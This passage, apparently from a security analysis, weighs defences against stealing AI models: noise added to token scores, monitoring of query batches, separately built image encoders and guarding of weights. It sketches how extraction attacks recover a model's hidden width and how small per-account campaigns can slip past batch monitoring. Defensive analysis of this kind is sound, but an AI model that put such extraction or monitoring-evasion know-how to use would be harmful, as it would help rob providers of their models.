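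Withholding information is also more reliable than adding noise to it. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) tested noise as a defence against attacks that find a language model's hidden width from its token scores. One kind of noise, which multiplied the scores row by row, made the model's output much worse without stopping the attack, probably because rescaling rows doesn't change how many are independent. A service that returns only text gives customers no scores to collect, but the provider also has fewer ways to disrupt copying. *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes that written answers are hard to alter without making them worse.

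Monitoring might help protect those answers, which seem more valuable to competitors than the image encoder. But the campaigns Anthropic reported in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account, less than half of a 1,500-query batch. To fill a batch, a provider would have to combine traffic from several accounts, which could dilute the thief's queries with other customers' queries.

A company that wants to sell image vectors could offer an encoder developed separately from the one in its flagship model. A copy of the service would then reveal less about how the flagship processes pictures. Google's embedding service is only partly separate, because it started from Gemini's weights. Building an independent encoder costs more, though starting from a strong open model can reduce the expense. There seems to be no published test of how much this separation would reduce attacks on the flagship,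 so the extra expense is hard to justify unless the company needs a separate encoder anyway.

Guarding the weights is the easiest measure to justify, because it is the only one that protects against theft of the exact encoder, and it also protects the much more valuable language model. The company's staff may find it harder to run experiments or move files, but customers aren't affected. The image encoder doesn't need a separate security budget, but the company should avoid publishing the same encoder in an open model, since guarding the flagship's copy would then be pointless.
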